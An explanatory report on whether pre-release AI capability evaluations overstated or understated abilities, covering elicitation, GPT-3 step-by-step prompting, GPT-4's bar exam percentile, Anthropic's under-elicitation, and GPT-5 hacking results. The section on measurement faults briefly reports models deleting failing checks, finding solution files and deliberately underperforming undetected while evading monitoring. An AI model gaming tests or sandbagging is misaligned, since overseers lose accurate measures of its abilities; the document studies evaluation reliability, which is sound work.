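# Did Tests Before Release Overstate or Understate What AI Models Can Do? The Evidence After Release

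## What an upward or downward evaluation error is

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour before its release. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and code and can operate other software. The developer usually runs the tests, and government institutes or nonprofit testers sometimes get early access to run their own. Testers look for useful abilities such as programming, and for dangerous ones such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

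A downward evaluation error (an understatement) occurs when an evaluation underestimates what a model can do, and an upward error (an overstatement) occurs when it overestimates this. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, evaluations before release test whether a model has any of a list of prespecified capabilities, and the results inform what the developer does next. A downward error can therefore lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs, while an upward error can lead it to hold back a useful model, or burden users with restrictions, for little gain in safety. After release, many more people work with the model, including some attackers, and what they manage to do with it can be compared with the original estimate.

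Many of these tests check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open a new kind of route to such harm, and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This version of the framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,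 2026).

### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators begin by deciding what they want to measure, and then choose or write tasks that seem to call for it. These might be exam questions, programming problems, or a practice network with a hidden file for the model to steal. They write a prompt that explains each task. For anything longer than answering a question they also need a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in many steps. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type into a computer, the scaffold carries it out and passes back the result, and the cycle repeats. It ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

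The next step is grading. A program can check whether the model found the hidden file, but essays and research plans need a human expert, or a second language model with a marking scheme. The evaluators then combine the grades into a score, and how they do this changes what the score means. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, its expected average over attempts is 20%. If the evaluators instead allow ten independent attempts and count the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

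Most of the skill in testing a model goes into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more computation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists techniques including asking the model to break a task into pieces, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Too little elicitation, called under-elicitation, gives a score below what the model can do.

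Elicitation can also push a score too high. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the tasks used for the final score will fit the prompts to the quirks of those tasks. To avoid this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), recommends as a rule of thumb tuning on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keeping the rest unseen for the final run. The protocol from METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do on their own, has evaluators review the model's failures and correct those that look spurious, meaning that a small fix would remove them. METR notes that the estimate will be too low if evaluators miss a spurious failure and too high if they excuse a real one.

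Finally, the evaluators compare the score with the threshold, which takes judgement. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores at which a model may have reached the capability in question. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then looks at all the evidence and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study by experts.

A verdict can change because the evidence has improved, as happened with Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in further tests the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Contamination,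 the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, might have contributed to that score, so OpenAI built a fresh version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The change of verdict was not an error in either direction, because "cannot rule out" described the evidence OpenAI had before these tests.

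### Why the result is an estimate

A score covers only the tasks in the test, while evaluators nearly always want to know about a wider class of tasks. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100, about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 30% to 50%. This range assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the wider class, which is rarely certain. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used only twelve tasks from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and warned that single tasks, each worth more than 8 percentage points, could sway the pattern. NIST, the US standards agency, has published statistical methods for using a model's answers on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to estimate its accuracy on the wider class, called "generalized accuracy",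 and the uncertainty of that estimate.

Adding more tasks would reduce sampling error, but not the error that comes from the choice of prompt, scaffold and budget. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation method is only a claim about one testing configuration. Models that fail without tools often succeed with them.

### The sign and size of an error

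Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard definition. In JCGM's *measurement error*, an entry in the international vocabulary of the field, an error is the measured value minus a reference value. For an evaluation:

error = estimate − later-established value

A positive error is an overstatement, and a negative error is an understatement. A laboratory can determine its error by measuring a trusted standard, such as a calibrated weight. No such standard exists for AI models, so the later value is only another estimate, based at best on better information. The sign of a small difference between the two values therefore means little.

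Subtracting the later value from the estimate works well for percentages but less well for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Time horizons can run from seconds to days. An estimate of 1 hour against a later value of 1.5 hours is a serious miss, while 10 hours against 10.5 hours is nearly right, but subtraction gives minus half an hour for both. The log ratio, ln(estimate / later value), gives −0.41 for the first and −0.05 for the second. It also treats halving and doubling as errors of the same size, so an estimate of half the later value scores −0.69 and an estimate of twice the later value scores +0.69. Zero means the two values agree, and a negative score still means the estimate was too low.

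### Too low for one purpose, too high for another

We can call an error upward or downward only after specifying the target quantity, which is what the estimate is meant to measure. This could be, for example, the most that a skilled attacker could get from the model, or what an ordinary user gets.

A hypothetical model scores 40% on a set of programming tasks before release. After release, an expert team with better tools gets 70% from it on the same kind of task, while ordinary users, who write short prompts and give up early, get 20%. If the 40% was an estimate of what experts could achieve, the error is 40 − 70 = −30 points, a large understatement. If it was an estimate of what ordinary users would achieve, the error is 40 − 20 = +20 points, an overstatement. People who compare the score with different later results can therefore disagree about whether it was too high or too low, even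 if they all calculate the error correctly.

OpenAI does name a target for its tests of dangerous abilities. They should approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract. This means using the strongest settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. But the AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can pay for. A score that is right for a state intelligence agency will therefore be too high for a lone amateur. The Astra results also depend on the level of access. OpenAI measured them with the access it planned to give defenders through a restricted programme called Daybreak Blue, which was configured differently from the default product.

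Benchmarks fall between these targets. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a large set of tasks is good for measuring average performance, while the frontier of what a model can do depends on its best performance, with enough money and help to get around incidental obstacles. One such effort, in which Anthropic had its Claude models build a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Benchmark scores therefore usually come from cheap attempts, so they fall below the model's best performance. The tasks are also tidy and precisely specified, which raises the scores above what the model would achieve on ordinary, messy work.

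### Where the gap comes from

The distance between an estimate and a later value can have several causes at once. It helps to split it into three parts:

estimate − later value = measurement faults + conditions gap + later tools

Measurement faults are errors within the test itself, and they can raise or lower a score. A bad grading program can reject correct answers. Ambiguous instructions and faults in the software that serves the model also lower scores. Contamination and loopholes raise them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists loophole cases in which models look up the answers online, delete the checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. A model may also underperform deliberately during a test, and according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do so without detection when testers pushed it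 to evade monitoring.

The conditions gap is the difference between the test's conditions and those of the target at the time of release. When the target is use by a skilled attacker, this gap includes under-elicitation. The test may have run perfectly but still understated what the model can do, because it used a smaller token budget or a cruder scaffold than the attacker would have used. When the target is ordinary use, the test tends to overstate what the model can do, because it left out the vague requests and unfamiliar software that real users bring.

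Later tools are improvements outside the model that come after its release, such as better scaffolds, new prompting methods and cheaper computation. They let people do more with the same model.

Suppose the grading program wrongly rejected five correct solutions out of the invented model's 100, so a sound version of the same test would have given it 45%. Suppose also that experts could have reached 60% with the tools available at release, and later reached 70% with newer tools. For simplicity, assume ordinary users got 20% at release and still do.

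| Source of the gap | Target: experts | Target: ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement faults | 40 − 45 = −5 | 40 − 45 = −5 |
| Conditions gap | 45 − 60 = −15 | 45 − 20 = +25 |
| Later tools | 60 − 70 = −10 | 20 − 20 = 0 |
| Total | −30 | +20 |

For ordinary users, the grading fault cancels part of a larger overstatement. If the evaluators repaired only the grader, their estimate for those users would become less accurate. In real cases, we can seldom separate the parts of an error this cleanly, because someone would have to rerun the old test with one change at a time. But we can usually tell, at least roughly, which part a piece of evidence bears on.

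A higher score achieved with later tools should count as an evaluation error only if the evaluators undertook to account for such tools. Someone who reports in March that a model solves 40% of the tasks with the best methods of that month has not made a mistake because a better scaffold appears in October. But if the same person says the model will stay below 50% for the coming year, and the scaffold takes it to 70%, that claim was wrong. In its framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, says it takes this uncertainty into account, and commits to reassessing as techniques change. A later, higher score is consistent with a lower bound, but it may count against a judgement based on that bound if the judgement allowed too little room for improvement. METR has published a brief report on research that could inform such an allowance, a "safety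 margin" added to a measured score for later enhancements. Evaluators who add a margin are making a forecast, which can be wrong. If the testers of the invented model had added 20 points and told the developer to plan for 60%, the experts' 70% would show that the forecast was 10 points too low.

How far ahead evaluators should look depends on how the model is released. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, it can test it again in six months and tighten the safeguards. But once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, it can't take them back, and anyone can keep improving the tools or train the model further. A score that covers only current tools therefore gives that developer only part of what it needs to know.

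### What later evidence can refute

Most evidence after release is of two kinds. One is a new demonstration of ability, where someone gets the model to do something the evaluation did not show it doing. The other is a failure of transfer, where a good benchmark result does not carry over to the real activity the benchmark was supposed to represent.

A single success refutes the claim that a model cannot do a task, provided the model did the work and the claim concerns what it could do at release. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. The claim that no AI agent could do this was therefore wrong. But as Kapoor and colleagues stress, a single run gives little idea of how often the agent would succeed. The human help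 also makes it a little harder to say how much of the success belongs to the agent.

For the same reason, a successful demonstration of a capability need not contradict a low test score. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 1% of attempts. A test of 100 independent attempts will produce no successes more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37), while an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. The tester's report of 0 out of 100 would be accurate, but it would be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model cannot break into such systems.

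A failure of transfer shows only that it was wrong to infer "will do well at the job" from "does well on the test". The score may still be correct, and the model may still have the ability, since users may have asked badly or ignored good answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between tests and the real world, describes an experiment with models trained to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks may have been accurate, but anyone who took similar scores to mean similar reliability in conversation would have been mistaken.

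It is much easier to show that a claim about the most a model can do was too low than that it was too high, because one good demonstration is enough. Disappointing experience among users does not show that the claim was too high, since someone more skilled might have done better. A critic has to find a fault in the original result, such as leaked answers or a loophole, or show that people who tried hard, with tools at least as good as the testers', could not reproduce it. People also publish successes more readily than long failed attempts, and this affects which errors come to light. Claims about ordinary use are easier to check in both directions, because a trial with a fair sample of users can come out above or below the estimate.

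## Early cases, 2020 to 2024: later prompting and a recalculated exam score

### Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020. The standard way to test it was few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few example questions into the prompt, each followed directly by its answer, and then asks a new question. This worked well for simple questions and badly for problems with several steps. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. A model given examples with only bare answers replied that the cafeteria now has 27 apples, when the correct answer is 9.

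In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewrote the examples to include the working. The model then subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 and answered 9. With eight such examples in the prompt, the score of a large GPT-3 family model rose from 15.6% to 46.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and from 33.8% to 91.7% on MultiArith, an older set.

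A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the examples were not necessary. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its reasoning. Then they gave the question and that reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer. On MultiArith, the model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Its GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%.

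The exact wording mattered a lot. "Let's think" gave 57.5% on MultiArith, "The answer is after the proof" gave 45.7%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search for a better phrase. The search found a longer version of the same instruction, which added only two or three points on each set, so the first phrase had already achieved most of the gain possible from this kind of wording. Other techniques could still add much more. When Kojima and colleagues had PaLM, a large Google model, write 40 step-by-step solutions to each GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, its score rose from 43.0% to 70.1%.

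Writing out the steps seems to help because the model needs the intermediate results in the text to work out the next step. Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from extra computation before the answer by having models write a row of dots first. The dots did not help, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. On GSM8K, LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% with ordinary prompting, 14.3% with the reasoning first, 6.4% with dots and 6.1% with the reasoning last.

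The gains also appeared only in large models and on problems with several steps. On one-step problems, the GPT-3-family model's score fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%, and small models often did worse with step-by-step examples than without them.

It would be easy to conclude from all this that testers in 2020 had underestimated GPT-3 by 60 points. But the headline results come from text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, although the tables in Wei's paper label it "GPT-3 175B". Kojima and colleagues also ran the original 2020 model, and it gained much less from the phrase. These are the percentages of MultiArith problems that each version solved:

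| Model | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples, answers only | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

The score rose about 75 points between the original model with the bare question and text-davinci-002 with the phrase added. Adding the phrase to the original model accounts for 16 of those points, roughly a fifth. The rest required a better model, so it is not evidence that anyone had misjudged the old one. OpenAI had not published details of the training data, so it is hard to say why the later versions responded so strongly to a single sentence.

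The results with worked examples are stronger evidence that the original score understated GPT-3's ability. The examples raised the original model's score from 8.1% to 44.3%, higher than text-davinci-001 scored with the same examples. GPT-3 could therefore do much more in 2020 than the 8.1% score suggested, but getting that performance took more skill than typing one sentence. Measured against the most a skilled user could get from the model, the error is 8.1 − 44.3, or about −36 points.

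Kojima and colleagues measured the 8.1% in 2022, using the prompting method that OpenAI had popularised with GPT-3, so it is not an estimate that OpenAI published before release. Step-by-step prompting came later, so 8% was a fair figure for the methods of 2020. The mistake, which several studies had more or less made, was to conclude from low scores that models of this kind could not reason through several steps.

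Anyone with access to the model could have typed the phrase on the first day. Reynolds and McDonell published a similar instruction in 2021 and showed it working on a simple arithmetic problem, but they did not measure its effect across a benchmark. By 2021 researchers had also reached 55% on GSM8K by training GPT-3 further on such problems and adding a second model to check its solutions. That was more than Wei and colleagues later got from text-davinci-002 by prompting. Some of the 55% probably came from skill the training added rather than skill GPT-3 already had, but the result should have made people reluctant to treat a few-shot score as the most a model could do.

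### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known overestimate of the period concerned GPT-4's result on a bar exam, the test for would-be lawyers in the United States. When OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023, it announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The Uniform Bar Exam is scored out of 400, with half the points for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the essays. The most common pass mark is 270.

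Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, began by accepting the score of 298 and looking for the source of the percentile. OpenAI's technical report explained how the company had calculated percentiles for other exams but not for this one, and the body that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned in a footnote to an early draft that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on its February 2019 chart, but GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on its July chart.

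The two charts differ because different people sit the exam in February. Most of them are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, so a score of 298 is at a much higher percentile in February.

The July exam also includes people retaking it, about 23% nationally, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 would rank among first-time takers alone. He assumed their scores follow a normal distribution. Their official average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the essays are scaled to match, so he doubled that to get an average of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then calculated the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. On this distribution, GPT-4's score of 298 is higher than the scores of about 62% of first-time takers.

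For a comparison with qualified lawyers, he removed everyone below 270. That is about 31% of first-timers, and GPT-4 had beaten all of them. Of every 100 first-timers, 69 remain, and GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of those, or 45%. (The abstract of the paper gives 48%, but the results section gives 45%, and the higher figure is what the method yields for a score of 300.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
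|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Relative to the three lower rows, OpenAI's claim was too high by 22, 28 and 45 percentile points. OpenAI's phrase was "test takers", and if that means everyone who sits the exam in a year, the right figure lies somewhere between the July and February ones. On OpenAI's own terms, then, the overstatement was probably no more than about 22 points. The 45-point figure answers a different question, how GPT-4 compares with people who qualify as lawyers. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-timers, or those who pass if the percentile should reflect how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. The researchers who first put GPT-4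 through the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

OpenAI's technical report called its percentiles conservative, meaning at the lower end of the plausible range, but the February figure is at the upper end, which counts against OpenAI.

Martínez then checked the score itself. He ran the multiple-choice half 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, against 75.7% in the original test. He had more doubts about the essays. The original graders were lawyers, but they did not report using an official marking scheme or having trained as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with model answers from Maryland without knowing what marks those answers had received. Independent lawyers who graded some of the essays blind gave marks at least as high as the original graders did, though presumably with the same limitations. If the true essay score were 9 points lower,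 GPT-4 would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st on essays among July candidates, but it would still have passed the exam comfortably.

OpenAI also somewhat understated the score that GPT-4 could get. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers. The better prompt would have raised its multiple-choice score from 158 to 164 and its total to 304, roughly the 75th percentile on the July chart. This error was smaller than OpenAI's overstatement of how GPT-4's score compared with people's.

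None of this required experience with GPT-4 after its release, and someone with the July chart could have made the main correction on launch day. Most of the progress between models remains after the recalculation, since GPT-3.5, the previous model, falls at about the 1st percentile among July candidates.

### Anthropic's admission in 2024

Unlike the mathematics and law exams in the first two cases, the evaluations in the next case inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic (2023) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to capability thresholds. An entry from 15 October 2024 lists several ways in which the company fell short of the policy in its first year. One was that some evaluations "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". The entry's examples are chain-of-thought prompting, the step-by-step method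 of 2022, and best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best.

Anthropic wrote that "we believe the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low" and that it was now keeping track of such gaps. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which Anthropic published the same day, is milder. There the company wrote that it might have obtained "slightly better model performance" with standard techniques, but that its evaluations still showed its models were "sufficiently far from the thresholds".

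An employee who had worked on the policy, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, gave a blunter and more precise account in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The employee wrote that "there was significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. On this account, the scores were too low but the verdicts were still right. Neither the log nor the announcement gives scores with and without the missing techniques, so the size of the error is unknown.

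Anthropic built some caution into its thresholds. The same employee explained that the company used "yellow lines", scores beyond which it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and set them below the level at which the capability would definitely be present. In one evaluation of autonomy, the line was success on half of five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

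But weak elicitation makes a model look further from a threshold than it is. The original GPT-3 went from 8% to 44% on MultiArith when its prompt included worked examples, and a similar gain would take a model most of the way to a 50% threshold. The missing prompts probably mattered much less for Anthropic's 2024 models, since by then many models wrote out their reasoning unprompted. Still, the argument depends on an estimate of how much better elicitation would have raised the scores. Anthropic also admitted in its log that, although its old policy called for a safety margin to cover a sixfold scaling-up of its models, the evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. The company had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" because its techniques could not produce confident predictions.

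Anthropic's testing clearly under-elicited the model because it left out step-by-step prompting. GPT-3's first testers could not have used this technique, but by 2024 it was more than two years old and any competent attacker would have known about it.

### Whether the hidden reserve has shrunk

Developers have since built this trick into their models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. They use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question for such a model is mostly redundant.

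Some researchers argue from this that models' untapped ability has shrunk, or at least not grown, since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning automatically searches for approaches that work, as clever prompters used to do by hand. It should therefore draw out most of what a model can do, at least on the kinds of task used in training and with about as much computation per attempt as training allowed. Spending far more computation on each attempt might give a model the abilities of models 6 to 12 months newer, but the cost would often make this impractical.

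Proponents of the argument make an exception for messy real-world tasks. Success on these tasks is hard to check, so training gets less feedback, and a model may have a good deal of unused ability. They suggest setting a rough bound by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model could do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the tidy ones it was trained on, and then checking whether that would be dangerous. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which messy tasks are as hard as which tidy ones.

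Critics reply that people are bad at allowing for techniques nobody has thought of yet. In 2020 hardly anyone could have named the sentence that would later quadruple GPT-3-family scores on word problems, so being unable to name a similar technique today is weak evidence that none exists. Critics also point out that developers put much more effort into building the next model than into finding out what the current one can do.

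For school mathematics the first side is probably right, since reinforcement learning suits this kind of task. The answer is less certain for dangerous abilities. No program can check whether a model's advice would enable a novice to complete weeks of laboratory work, and a determined group might put far more effort into eliciting that advice than any tester did.

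## GPT-5 and hacking: the system card against an outside company's results

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported that it was about as good at hacking as o3, the company's reasoning model from April. Eight days later XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, reported that GPT-5 had roughly doubled the performance of its hacking agent. Both results can be correct, because the companies ran GPT-5 with different software and compared it with different models.

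### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, covers two kinds of hacking test. One kind is capture-the-flag challenges, taken from hacking contests, in which the model has to break a program or a code to find hidden text called the flag. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges at high-school, college and professional level, and gave the model a Linux computer with common hacking tools. It ran 16 attempts per challenge and reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, which still had the highest score on the professional challenges.

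In a cyber range, the model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI ran 30 attempts at each of five scenarios, four "light" and one "medium". GPT-5 solved none of them without hints. A smaller version, GPT-5 mini, solved one light scenario twice. When the prompt included a rough plan of attack, GPT-5 occasionally solved two light scenarios, and GPT-5 mini became the first model to solve the medium one.

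It is odd that GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5, which is the larger model. OpenAI said the likely reason was that GPT-5's attempts were typically shorter, so GPT-5 may have been stopping too soon. The results without hints are weak evidence of this, because a model that succeeds on 7% of attempts has about a one in eight chance of failing 30 in a row. The gap was larger with hints.

The card also includes results from an outside tester, Pattern Labs, which gave the model 50 turns at each of its own challenges. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Here it did beat o3, solving several challenges that o3 had failed and doing better on those that both could solve.

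OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not meet its High threshold for cybersecurity, which requires a model to remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. A model could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI warned, as it usually does, that the results were probably lower bounds on the model's abilities.

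### What XBOW reported

XBOW's agent is an elaborate scaffold with tools designed for language models, separate agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, a coordinator that decides what to try next, and programs that check whether each exploit (a working attack on a flaw) is real. Before GPT-5, the agent worked best with an "alloy" of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, in which the calls in a single attempt are divided between the two models. XBOW (2025) reports that the alloys it tried did better than either of their models alone, so GPT-5 had a strong baseline to beat.

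These are the main results from de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*:

| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini alloy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median steps to an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False alarms for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
| Share of the other engine's finds recovered in one run | 23% | 70% |

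XBOW (2026) later described the benchmark as a set of open-source applications, each frozen at a version with a known flaw. XBOW also ran the agent on live websites whose owners invite such testing through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

The two percentages in the last row of the table refer to different lists of flaws. In a single run with GPT-5, XBOW's agent found 70% of the flaws it had found with the alloy. In a single run with the alloy, it found 23% of the flaws it had found with GPT-5. Neither figure is a success rate over all the flaws in the targets, since nobody knows how many there are.

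If the alloy's list had 100 flaws, GPT-5 found 70 of them. If those 70 were the whole overlap and made up 23% of GPT-5's list, then GPT-5's list had about 300 flaws (70 / 0.23). This estimate is rough because XBOW may have built each list from several runs. GPT-5 also missed 30% of the alloy's finds. Some of those misses are probably luck, since an agent may not find all the same flaws when it repeats a run, and XBOW did not report how often each engine found its own flaws again. But such luck would lower both the 70% and the 23%, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

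XBOW had a commercial reason to credit its scaffold for GPT-5's performance. It didn't say how many live targets it tested, so "nearly twice as many" could rest on small numbers. It also admitted that its checking program had occasionally accepted false exploits from GPT-5 for cross-site scripting, a common web flaw, so a few of the extra finds may not be real. But these problems seem too small to explain a rise from 55% to 79%, which cut the failure rate by more than half.

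### Level and ranking

De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were "not disputing" OpenAI's assessment, but also that GPT-5 must have much more expertise than OpenAI's tests had brought out. There are two possible errors here. OpenAI may have understated the level of GPT-5's ability, meaning how much it can do, or it may have got the ranking wrong, meaning whether GPT-5 is better than o3. The ideal experiment would run both models in both scaffolds on the same tasks. The published results leave gaps:

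| Setup | o3 | GPT-5 | Sonnet/Gemini alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contest challenges | About equal to GPT-5 | About equal to o3 | No result |
| Pattern Labs' challenges | Weaker than GPT-5 | Stronger than o3 | No result |
| XBOW's benchmark | No published score | 79% | 55% |

XBOW's results are good evidence that OpenAI's tests underestimated how much a skilled team could do with GPT-5. The size of the underestimate is unknown, because XBOW used different tasks and its 79% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's contest score. Much of the 79% is also due to XBOW's scaffold, which reached 55% with other models. But a skilled attacker would have a scaffold too, so the performance of the whole system is the right measure of what such a team could do.

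A second outside test, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025), used hardly any scaffold. The researchers entered GPT-5 in three live hacking contests for the nonprofit Palisade Research. They pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and showed the model the error message when an answer failed. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in the hardest contest and beat about 90% and 92% of teams in the other two. The challenges were new, which rules out contamination. GPT-5 solved one challenge, which required recovering a secret key from 19 signed messages, in 35 minutes. The human teams that solved it took a median of almost six hours.

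These ranks are less impressive than they sound, because GPT-5 solved only 10 challenges across the three contests and the 368 teams include every team that solved at least one. The solving times are also for GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses more computation by reasoning in parallel and for which OpenAI's card gives no hacking results. But Reworr and colleagues show that an ordinary subscriber could get strong results on some hard problems without anything like XBOW's platform. They did not enter o3, so their results don't show how GPT-5 compares with it.

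XBOW's results add little evidence on how GPT-5 compares with o3. The alloy contained no OpenAI model, and the only direct remark about o3 is that XBOW "didn't get much joy" out of it. De Moor and Ziegler said that GPT-5 fitted their system better than OpenAI's earlier models, but they gave no scores. The best evidence that GPT-5 was better than o3 at hacking is in OpenAI's own card, where Pattern Labs compared the two models directly. OpenAI said only that GPT-5 was no better on its own contest and range tests. It may well have been right about those, but it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5 was no better at hacking in general.

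A ranking can change with the scaffold because a scaffold helps some models more than others. XBOW found that early reasoning models did worse in its system than non-reasoning models. Finding a flaw in a website takes a lot of exploration, and these models tried to reason their way to the answer first. DeepSeek R1 once spent many minutes thinking before it sent the site any request, then wrote an elaborate attack in which every address was wrong. GPT-5 instead wrote long sequences of commands that explored the site and acted on what they found. This approach would help more in a scaffold that gives the model many chances to explore than on a short contest problem.

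### Whether the threshold decision would have changed

A correct ranking would not have changed OpenAI's decision, because a model can be clearly better than o3 and still fall short of the High threshold. Pattern Labs thought this was true of GPT-5, which it judged better than o3 but likely to give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The ranking does affect the reassuring argument that a model no more capable than one already on sale adds little risk.

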